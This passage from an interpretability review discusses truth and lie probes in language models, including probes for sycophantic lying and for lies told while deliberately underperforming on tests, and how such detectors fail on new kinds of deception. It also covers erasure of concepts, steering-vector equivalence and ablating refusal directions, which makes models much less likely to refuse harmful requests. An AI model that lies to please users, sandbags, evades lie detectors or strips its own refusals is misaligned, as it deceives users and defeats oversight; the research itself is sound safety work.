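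Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three cases at different depths of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. Affirmative probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, the two directions explained about equal shares of the variance. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probes transferred well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. Their results also mean that the affirmative and negated truth directions can fail this section's criterion at one layer and pass it at another.

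### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two camps by proposing that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those useful in all domains to those useful in only one.

Their main datasets contain true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
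- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (such as inferences from "if A then B")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether a described action is wrong)

The first four sets have about 1,200 statements each, written by Gemini-3-Pro and filtered by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 statements adapted from an existing collection.

They added two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. The response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. The honest comparison used the same question and biography, but the user favoured the model's original answer. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement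 violated the user's expectation and counted as the lie. They also took lies from three existing benchmarks, where models lied about insider trading, in role-play, and when deliberately underperforming on tests.

In Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 33, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five truth types transferred well to one another (0.99 from definitional to empirical, for example) and to some of the benchmarks, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. A single probe fitted on all the domains together still did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

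The joint probe's direction, which Ying and colleagues call a general truth direction, cannot represent literal truth. The expectation-inverted set labels true statements as lies, while the factual sets label false statements as lies, so a probe that succeeds on both must respond to truth in opposite ways depending on the prompt. A better description is something like honesty relative to what the user asked for. Reversing the sign of the probe that scored 0.28 gives 0.72, so that probe partly tracked literal truth and failed partly because of how the labels were defined.

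Transfer also depends on how developers trained the model. Probes fitted on the factual, logical and fictional types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had only learned to predict text. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with stronger probe regularisation.

### Correlated scores and the Mahalanobis cosine

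Ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC between these domains (R² = 0.56). The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98%. For two probes w_A and w_B, Ying and colleagues define it as

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the total covariance of the activations in the test domain. This looks like geometry, but it is a statement about predictions. The two probes' scores on an activation h are w_A·h and w_B·h. Their covariance over the test data is w_Aᵀ Σ w_B, and their variances are the two terms under the root. The formula is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores. One can compute it by running both probes on the test texts and correlating two columns of numbers.

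For example, the earlier vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.32 but a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 on data where the second coordinate is fixed. Activations in Ying and colleagues' data vary mostly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still produce nearly the same scores.

To see why the correlation should track AUROC, take B's own probe to be the best linear predictor of B's labels. Whatever it gets wrong is then uncorrelated with any linear score, so

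corr(A's score, label) = corr(A's score, B's score) × corr(B's score, label)

If B's probe is nearly perfect, the last factor is close to 1, so the Mahalanobis cosine is close to r, the correlation between A's score and the label.

Now suppose that the classes are balanced and that A's scores are Gaussian in each, with a standard deviation of 1 and means s apart. Coding the label as ±1, its covariance with the score is s/2, and the score's total variance is 1 + s²/4. This gives

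r = s / √(4 + s²)

The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean s and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Eliminating s gives

AUROC = Φ(√2·r / √(1 − r²))

Correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.95. The first three points lie almost on a straight line, and the curve flattens only near the top. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove both relations that make up this formula and repeat the measurements in three models, on 24 datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for ordinary cosine.

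The 0.98 figure follows largely from the definitions of AUROC and correlation, and would hold for many kinds of data besides a language model's activations. The Mahalanobis cosine also can't forecast transfer before test labels are available, because computing it requires a probe fitted on labelled examples from the test domain. Anyone who has those labels can measure the transfer AUROC directly. The result is still useful because it shows which geometry matches predictive agreement, and that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes' predictions disagree.

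The relation weakens when the reference is not close to the best linear probe. With mean differences as references, R² fell to 0.79.

 

By the same formula, the scores of a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 share only 56% of their variance with the label. Two probes can both be good detectors in a domain and still disagree about many individual texts, so the correlation between their scores is worth reporting alongside the AUROC.

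### How transfer can miss a shared direction

A transfer test evaluates a frozen probe, so it cannot determine whether some other vector would work in both domains.

Let activations have three coordinates with independent Gaussian noise. In the first, true and false statements differ by 2 in both domains, with a noise standard deviation of 1. In the second, they differ by 2 in domain A only, and the noise is just 0.25. The third is the same as the second, but for domain B. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the best probes:

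A: (1, 16, 0)

B: (1, 0, 16)

The truth directions for A and B have a cosine of 0.004. A's probe has an AUROC of 1.00 on A but 0.63 on B, because the second coordinate, which it weights heavily, contributes only noise on B. The first coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.92 in both domains, even though their truth directions are unrelated by the usual standards.

In the same example, the sum of the two probes, (2, 16, 16), scores 1.00 in both domains, and so does (0, 16, 16), which ignores the shared coordinate. A joint probe that works in every domain may therefore be several domain-specific detectors added together. Its accuracy shows that one vector can predict the labels in every domain, but not that the model represents a single variable.

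Azizian and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. A probe fitted on all seven of their tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven task-specific probes, and only slightly worse than the task-specific probes themselves. Ying and colleagues found something similar with their joint probe. Azizian and colleagues did see large losses on a task left out of the fitting. Even the best weighted sum of the other six probes did worse than the task's own probe, and a nonlinear mixture of 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe.

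Testing a probe on a domain left out of its training is a harder and more informative test. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on examples from every domain where they report success, and they warn that new kinds of deception may evade a broadly trained detector. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes such a case from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. A probe trained on paired instructions to be honest or dishonest failed on lies about hazardous knowledge, and only a probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded.

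The two teams also measured different things. Azizian and colleagues labeled whether the model's own answer was correct, while the five truth types concern statements that the researchers supplied. If a model represents these two properties separately, both teams could be right.

### Erasing a concept with INLP and LEACE

Better evidence about shared directions comes from removing some of them and checking which probes still work. Ying and colleagues used two erasure methods.

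*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear probe, removes the activations' component along the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85%, so the vectors still contained information about gender bias.

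The number of rounds is not a measure of how many concepts there are. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with a mean difference of (1, 3) and a best probe of (1, 0.03), removing the probe's direction leaves a mean difference of about (−0.09, 2.97). A second probe can use this remaining difference, even though the example has only one label and started with one mean difference.

*LEACE* (2023) avoids the repetition. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all the classes have the same mean activation. The method makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the classes, and then undoes the rescaling. For two classes this comes to

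h′ = h − Δμ·[w·(h − μ)] / (w·Δμ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where μ is the overall mean and Σ the total covariance. The method detects the concept with the best probe, w, and subtracts along the mean difference, Δμ. It needs only one step because the mean difference it subtracts is the whole of the gap between the classes.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose true statements always score 0, while false ones score −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. Both means are 0, but a false statement outranks a true one only a third of the time. One should therefore check the AUROC after erasure instead of assuming that it is 0.5.

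### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues adapted INLP to separate general directions from domain-specific ones. They fitted a probe on all domains together, removed its direction, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally ran INLP on each domain alone. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

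This shows that the activations contain both general and specific directions. The general ones could still be sums of specific ones, as in the three-coordinate example, and the specific ones may partly reflect topic or phrasing.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one truth type, refitted the probes for the others, and tested transfer again. Probes for the erased type fell to chance. The rest still worked perfectly in their own domains, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. If erasing one type breaks transfer between two different types, that transfer must have relied on directions all three shared. In a rough model of these losses, most of the shared structure belonged to groups of three to six domains. The model assumes that the contributions of separate subspaces to AUROC add up, so the exact groups deserve little weight.

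Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions to find out whether the model uses these directions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring but not for control.

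That is a strong conclusion to draw from such a small effect. A change of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and the gains came mainly on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer. The questions were factual, as were most of the domains behind the specific directions, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. All the directions were probe weights, which are often poor for steering, and all had the same coefficient, regardless of how much each disrupted the model. The experiment does show that a direction's accuracy across domains is a poor guide to the effect of adding it.

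### Asking the model whether a statement is true

Poulis and colleagues kept the statements fixed and changed the prompt. In one condition, Llama-3.1-8B received only a statement. In another, the prompt first asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". The truth directions from the two conditions had low cosine similarity through the early and middle layers, and for simple facts they were almost orthogonal. Directions from differently worded questions were much closer to one another.

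These are ordinary cosines, so they may exaggerate the difference, but the predictions changed as well. At some layers, probes fitted on bare statements about cities lost much of their accuracy on the same statements when the prompt asked for a judgement. But asking for a judgement improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts on bare statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgement.

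Extra words alone do not explain the improvement. A nonsense prefix ("Green table running bright.") and a plain instruction to read the sentence both shifted the directions, though by less, and barely changed transfer. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. But when Poulis and colleagues kept the question and dropped the word "Answer", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. One possible reason is that a probe placed after "Answer:" picks up the reply the model is about to give, which would be similar for arithmetic and geography. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' replies, so their data cannot distinguish this explanation from a shared representation of truth.

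On harder tasks, transfer scores need to be compared with the ceiling, which is the score of the task's own probe. A probe fitted on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements that required counting among five, where the task's own probe reached 0.82, so the first probe failed to transfer. For three-step arithmetic in the questioned condition, the task's own probe reached only 0.59, so a low transfer score there is almost no evidence about whether the directions match.

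## Equal effects under steering, tested on refusal directions

Two directions can classify every text the same way and still change the model differently when added to its activations. Even a direction that detects a concept accurately may not steer as intended, as Ying and colleagues found with their general truth direction. Anyone who wants to control a model with a direction will therefore compare directions by their steering effects.

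To define equal effects, fix a set of prompts and a measure m, such as the probability of refusal. Write m(x, a·v) for its value on prompt x when steering with a·v. Then v and w are steering-equivalent, within a tolerance δ, if some positive number c satisfies

|m(x, a·v) − m(x, c·a·w)| ≤ δ

for every prompt x in the set and every strength a in the range of interest. The number c is an exchange rate between the two vectors. If c is 2, w needs twice the dose. Most experiments test a weaker condition, in which only the averages over prompts have to agree.

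For two vectors v and w to have equal effects, the ratio between the strengths that give the same refusal rate must be constant across all strengths. If both vectors raise the refusal rate smoothly from 10% to 100%, every strength of v has some strength of w that gives the same rate, so a match at one strength shows only that both can cause refusals.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose the probability of refusal at steering strength a is 1 / (1 + exp(2 − a)) under v and 1 / (1 + exp(2 − a/2)) under w. At strength 10, both vectors make the model refuse at least 95% of the time. At strength 3, the rates are 73% and 38%. The two are equivalent with c = 2, since w at strength 2a has the same effect as v at strength a, but this can't be determined from the results at strength 10, where both rates are close to 100%. A fair test needs several strengths, including some at which the outcome is neither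 rare nor nearly certain.

The two directions' side effects have to match too. A vector that garbles the model's output may stop it from answering, and a classifier may label that a refusal. Sadeghi and Becker's disruption budget guards against this. A random vector of the same length is also a useful control, because it shows how much of the effect any vector of that length would produce.

The measure must also be able to detect a difference. If a formality score doesn't respond to steering with v, then v, w and no steering will look equivalent. Small samples can also hide a difference. It takes almost 200 independent prompts per direction to show with 95% confidence that two refusal rates near 50% are within 10 percentage points of each other, even if the observed rates are identical.

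Finally, recording only whether the model refuses can hide important differences between two vectors. One may make it refuse because a request is dangerous, and the other because the request is unclear.

### The null-space argument

Vectors that point in quite different directions can have equal effects if the model's output doesn't depend on the difference between them. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this to argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector.

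Let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities, as a function of the activation h. For small pushes,

o(h + a·v) ≈ o(h) + a·Jv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of h. It has one row per token in the vocabulary and d columns. Now take a vector n with Jn = 0. For any number β,

J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

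so v and v + βn change the logits equally. All such vectors n together form the null space of J, which has d − rank(J) dimensions. If it has even one dimension, infinitely many vectors match v. With J = (1, 0), for example, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) both raise the only logit by 1, although their cosine is −0.6.

The algebra is correct, but it requires J to have a nonzero null space. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J can have rank d, which leaves only the zero vector in its null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume only that the rank is at least 1, which doesn't rule this out. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and Jn has to be zero for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect different prompts to share a null space, because they think the output depends on relatively few dimensions of the activation. Even then, attention can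 carry the effect of steering to later tokens, so a component that leaves the next token unchanged may still affect the ones after it.

An approximate version is more plausible. The model may hardly respond to many directions at ordinary steering strengths, and experiments can measure how many.

### How much of the activation space is invisible

Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts through Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B and counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably. They found 116 to 139 such directions out of 2,048 in Qwen, and 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama. They treated the remaining directions as having no effect on the output and reported their share as 86% to 94%, but their formula gives 93% to 99% when applied to these counts.

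However, 200 activations can vary around their mean along at most 199 directions, so at least 90% of Qwen's activation space would have counted as invisible regardless of what the later layers did with it. Steering along a direction may also change the output a great deal even if activations don't vary along it in ordinary text. The argument concerns the null space of the Jacobian, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown it to be the same as the null space they measured.

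They also tested behaviour directly, on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Vectors from different extraction methods had cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores of the steered texts differed by a Cohen's d of less than 0.27. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are Gaussian, a d of 0.27 means that a random text from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random text from the other group about 58% of the time.

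Whether a difference of 0.27 is small depends on how far steering moved the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot scores against steering strength and say that steering reliably shifts behaviour, but they don't report the size of the shift from unsteered text. If it were only 0.3, the difference would be nearly as large as the whole effect. The negative cosines make this worth checking, since a vector with a cosine of −0.54 to another pushes partly in the opposite direction.

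In a second test, they added to v a random perpendicular vector of the same length. The sum still contains all of v and has a cosine of 0.71 with it, so similar scores would mainly show that steering still works when noise is added. Cohen's d still reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attributed this to higher variance in the classifiers for those traits, but more variance in the scores normally makes d smaller.

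The added vector also has a clear effect on the logits. In Qwen, adding it to v moved the logits 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as steering with v alone had moved them from their unsteered values. In Llama, the ratio was 0.54 to 0.84. Some of this movement may not matter, since raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a change of this size is hard to treat as no change.

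Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They measure the distance between the logits under v and the logits under v plus the perpendicular vector, then divide it by the distance between the logits under v and the logits under a random vector alone. The ratio was always below 1, which they take to mean that perpendicular perturbations disrupt the model less than random ones.

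Perturbations that are just as disruptive as random ones would give the same result, by simple geometry. Suppose v and any random vector each shift the logits by a distance L, in perpendicular directions. Adding a random vector to v then moves the logits by L, while replacing v with a random vector moves them by √2·L. The ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the five ratios measured in Qwen ranged from 0.67 to 0.73.

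In Llama the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, mostly because v moves the logits further than a random vector does. For formality, steering with v moved the logits by 119, and the added vector moved them by 64. If shifts of those sizes were perpendicular, the random vector's logits would be √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135 away from those under v. The measured distance was 137.

The example with J = (1, 0) still refutes the idea that equal behaviour identifies a single direction, but the experiments don't establish how many different vectors are equivalent in these models. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that extra assumptions, such as sparsity, might single out one vector, but they haven't tested this.

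### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that write code

In a more extreme but informal example, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector that made the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat reply in Python when applied at layer 8. He then searched for more vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, that led to the same activations at layer 16. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python.

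The null-space argument does not easily explain why as many as 800 perpendicular vectors would have the same effect. Suppose the model writes code whenever its activation moves far enough along one unit direction g. The squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 of them can have a typical cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors had lengths of up to about 20, so a typical one would move the activation by at most 0.7 along g. A random vector of length 20 in 2,048 dimensions typically moves it by 20/√2048, or 0.44, in one direction or the other, so some random vectors should produce code too. The nonlinearity of the layers between 8 and 16 may be a better explanation, because a nonlinear function can send many unrelated inputs to nearly the same output.

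The vectors were not equally effective at the same length. The original had a length of 7, and when Jacob G-W shortened some of the new ones to 7, they stopped working. The average of the first 20 also failed, but averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of similar length gives a vector about √20 times shorter. Averages that Jacob G-W scaled back up did produce code.

The experiment used one small model, and the quantitative comparison used a single prompt and token position. The search also selected for vectors that matched the original's effect. Still, the result shows that two vectors with a cosine of zero can have very similar effects on what the model writes.

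### Equal averages on different examples

Experiments usually compare average effects, which can be equal even when two vectors raise the score on different prompts. If v raises the score by 2 on prompt A and lowers it by 1 on prompt B, and w lowers it by 1 on A and raises it by 2 on B, both have an average effect of 0.5.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, compares steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Some prompts include an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some include five worked examples, and some already contain the answer. Pairs of vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest were mostly between vectors from prompts that contained the answer and vectors from prompts that didn't.

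On average, no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others. Behaviours that were easy to steer with vectors from one kind were usually easy to steer with vectors from the rest, with many correlations above 0.8. For individual questions, the correlations varied much more, and some were negative. The vector from prompts with five examples tended to help on questions where several others did not.

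The thesis measures the difference between the logits of two answers. This involves no random sampling, so chance variation in generated text cannot explain the disagreement. On about a third of all questions, steering moved the difference the wrong way. The vectors are roughly equivalent when their effects are averaged, but clearly not equivalent prompt by prompt. The prompt-by-prompt result is the relevant one for someone who needs steering to work on a particular kind of question.

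### Eleven kinds of refusal

The refusal direction is the best-known direction that researchers identify by its effects. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in 13 open chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones. This suggested that refusal might have one mechanism, but their extraction prompts concerned only harm. Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that ask for something they can't do, or that treat the model as a person.

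*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven such categories. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, and harmless prompts that look dangerous. The other four are incomplete requests, requests with no determinate answer, requests the model cannot support, and requests that treat the model as human. For each category, the researchers took the difference of means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

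In Gemma-2-9B, the reported cosines between refusal directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest is −0.06, between the directions for incomplete requests and for harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the highest is 0.92, between those for hate speech and for help with crimes. Ten of the directions also share one pool of harmless prompts, which raises their cosines with each other. Directions extracted from repeated samples of a single category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Those figures are somewhat inflated because the samples overlap. Two samples of 32 from the 50 hate-speech prompts, for example, must share at least 14. But this overlap can't explain the gap between cosines within a category and cosines across categories, so most of the directions are distinct by the standard of split-half agreement.

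The researchers then steered with each direction on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each kind. At the main strength, every direction made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Most directions did nearly the same in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The direction for incomplete requests raised refusals to only 65% of harmful and 70% of harmless prompts in Llama, and had no visible effect in Qwen, where the rates were 50% and 47%.

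Even the matching results are weak evidence that the directions are equivalent, because a model that refuses almost everything would hide any difference in their effects. The appendix also gives results for weaker steering, where the directions' effects do differ. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
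|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 22% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanising requests | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Indeterminate requests | 22% | 40% | 71% | 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

At strength 30, the rates ranged from 38% to 82%, a spread much too wide to be due to chance with 100 harmless prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the near-identical behaviour in their main results occurs at high strength, and that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength.

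Some of the directions may still be equivalent at different strengths. The humanising and indeterminate directions at strength 60 gave about the same rates as the crime and hate-speech directions at strength 30, which fits the idea that they need about twice the strength for the same effect. The direction for incomplete requests doesn't fit, since it reached only 47% at strength 60. The match also rests on just one pair of strengths, because the others gave rates near the minimum or maximum, or had no counterpart at twice the strength.

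The unsteered refusal rate is also uncertain. Gemma should refuse half of each kind of prompt without steering, yet at strength 10 it refused 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts and 89% to 97% of the harmful ones. It seems more likely that the two measurements don't share a baseline than that a slight push along any of the eleven directions makes Gemma far better at telling harmful from harmless. The appendix includes an unsteered run for Llama, and the measured rates there were 44% and 26% rather than 50% each. Strengths up to 1.0 barely raised Llama's refusals of harmless prompts, and the next strength in the tables is 2.5, where most directions are close to the ceiling.

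### How the model refuses

Steered models also gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the direction. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the humanising direction made it reply that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. It said it didn't understand when steered with the direction for incomplete requests.

To measure this, they steered with each direction on 25 harmful prompts that the model normally refuses, and had another language model sort the replies by the reason given. In Gemma, all the refusals under the humanising and unsupported directions cited the model's limited abilities. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 76% cited an unclear request. Safety was the most common reason under all seven safety and policy directions, at 56% to 100%.

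The pattern was weaker in the other two models. The humanising direction produced mostly safety refusals in Qwen, and 48% of the refusals it produced in Llama were about safety. The sorting also can't separate directions within the safety group, since a refusal about hate speech and one about crime both count as safety.

Differences in topic could explain the differences in style. To test this, the researchers rewrote the extraction prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then steered Gemma on 50 prompts with directions extracted from the new prompts. Turning safety prompts into requests for something the model can't do raised refusals citing limited ability from 6 to 26. The other five rewrites changed the number of refusals giving the intended reason by between −3 and +7, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 50 prompts.

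These results also raise doubts about what the refusal rate measures. The classifier matched human labels on 96% of the replies on which three annotators agreed, but it tends to count requests for clarification as refusals. When someone asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and the classifier labelled that a refusal. A direction that makes the model say it needs more context can therefore score as highly as one that makes it object to crime.

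A vector can change what a model says when it refuses, even if the refusal rate cannot rise. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested ten prompts that asked Gemma-2-9B for its system prompt or similar information, which it normally declines to give. They added the mean activation difference between harmful and neutral prompts at layer 20. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time and stayed coherent, but it began to talk about harm. As the steering strength increased, words and phrases from a list about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16.

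The test used only ten prompts, but the change was consistent. Half of the unsteered replies contained nothing from the list, while at the highest strength every reply contained at least 3.8 matches per 100 tokens. Part of the rise reflects stock phrasing, because the list includes expressions such as "I cannot provide". The main effect also appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37. In that model, however, steering more strongly or at later layers soon made the output break down.

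The reverse test used the mean difference between questions about the model and neutral questions. Adding this direction to harmful prompts raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe the harm direction's effect as about ten times larger, but its increase of 7.82 is about three times the 2.54 found here, and the two increases were measured with different word lists. The experiment is better evidence that the directions differ than it is for any particular ratio between their effects.

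### Shared latents and uneven ablation

The eleven directions may all cause refusals because they contain many of the same parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for those parts. For each category, the paper ranked SAE latents by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered.

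Averaging the decoder vectors of the top ten latents gave a new steering vector for each category. At the highest strength, these vectors made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones. Vectors from random latents had much weaker effects that didn't grow steadily with strength. Adding up the decoder vectors of the top-ranked latents, weighted by how active each latent was on a prompt, gave reconstructions of the mean-difference directions that had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

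Two different directions can use the same latents. For example, if d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular decoder vectors of equal length, then 3d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + 3d₂ use the same two latents but have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If either latent can trigger a refusal, both vectors will cause one, though the wording may differ.

It is less clear how much the categories share. The researchers listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each category and found that 878 to 893 appeared on all eleven lists, depending on the layer. But Khindkar and Povarova report an average of about 91 active latents per token for an SAE of this size at layer 20 of the same model, so many of the 1,000 may hardly ever have been active on either set of prompts. Latents with a difference of zero are tied, and if the ranking breaks ties in the same order every time, the lists will overlap whether or not the categories share anything.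 Comparing harmful prompts with a common pool of harmless ones adds further overlap.

Ablation produced much less uniform results than strong steering. The researchers projected out each category's direction in turn and measured the share of refusals that disappeared on a common set of prompts. In Gemma, this removed between 0% and 14% of refusals, depending on the category, even though adding any one of these directions had made Gemma refuse almost everything. The range was 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen. Adding a direction can therefore be enough to cause refusals even if the direction isn't necessary for the refusals the model would make anyway.

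In the appendix, directions from mixtures of all eleven categories remove only 27% to 46% of refusals on average. The main results give 70% to 87% for such a direction, which would be good evidence for a shared core, but the appendix lists those figures for directions that the researchers built in other ways.

Another test ablated a single safety direction. In Gemma, at most 15% of the refusals in any safety or policy category remained, compared with 34% to 45% in the other four categories. This suggests the other refusals partly depend on something else. But in the comparison of all eleven directions, ablating the general safety direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The two experiments must have used different vectors or different settings, although the paper describes both vectors as safety directions.

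## Ablation and swapping: tests of causal interchangeability

Steering shows how a model responds when researchers add a direction to its activations, which may differ from how the model uses the same information without intervention. The weak effects of ablating Gemma's refusal directions suggest such a difference. Two directions are causally interchangeable if either can replace the other in the model's own computation. To test this, researchers can remove one direction and measure the effect on the other, or copy values from one prompt to another along each direction and compare the results.

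### Cross-ablation

In cross-ablation, one removes direction u, then checks whether v's coordinate still varies with the concept as before and whether steering with v or ablating it still changes behaviour. One then repeats the test with u and v exchanged. Cross-ablation removes one direction at a time, unlike INLP and LEACE, which try to remove everything a linear probe could use.

Part of the result is plain geometry. Ablating u changes v's coordinate from v·h to

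v·h − (v·u)(u·h)

If the cosine v·u is 0.6 and both coordinates are 5, ablating u leaves a coordinate of 2 along v. At the layer of the ablation, this result provides no information beyond the cosine. Changes in later layers are informative because those layers compute new values from the altered activation.

Both halves of the test matter because the effect of ablation can be one-sided. If a model first recognises harm and then derives refusal from it, ablating the harm direction also weakens the refusal signal, but ablating the refusal direction leaves the harm signal intact. This result suggests that the directions represent two variables, one computed from the other.

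Cross-ablation needs a random direction as a control. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. In 19 instruction-tuned models, ablating a fitted direction left between −3% and 15% of this influence, while ablating a random direction left 75% to 106%. Ablating the fitted direction only at the token of the first answer, in one layer, left 16% to 88% of the influence, because part of the information had already reached later tokens.

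A second control is to compare two estimates of the same direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) extracted a direction for a behaviour it calls derailing from each half of its examples, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Ablating one reduced derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50, and ablating the other reduced them from 23 to 5. The gap between 9 and 5 could easily be chance, so a gap of that size between u and v would not show that they differ.

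### How much an ablation removes

Ablation sets a coordinate to zero, which is rarely a neutral value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablations and swaps on one scale. They take two prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If m is the midpoint of the coordinate's two natural values, Δ is the other prompt's value minus this prompt's own, and a is the value that the researcher sets, the dose is

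λ = 2(m − a) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the prompt unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the prompt the other class's value.

In the earlier example, the coordinate averaged 5 for harmless prompts and 9 for harmful ones. For a harmful prompt with these values, m is 7 and Δ is −4, so setting the coordinate to zero is a dose of −3.5, which moves it far past the harmless value. For a harmless prompt, the same ablation is a dose of 3.5, which moves the coordinate further from the harmful value. Two directions for one concept can therefore seem to differ under ablation just because their coordinates lie at different distances from zero. Setting each coordinate to its midpoint avoids this.

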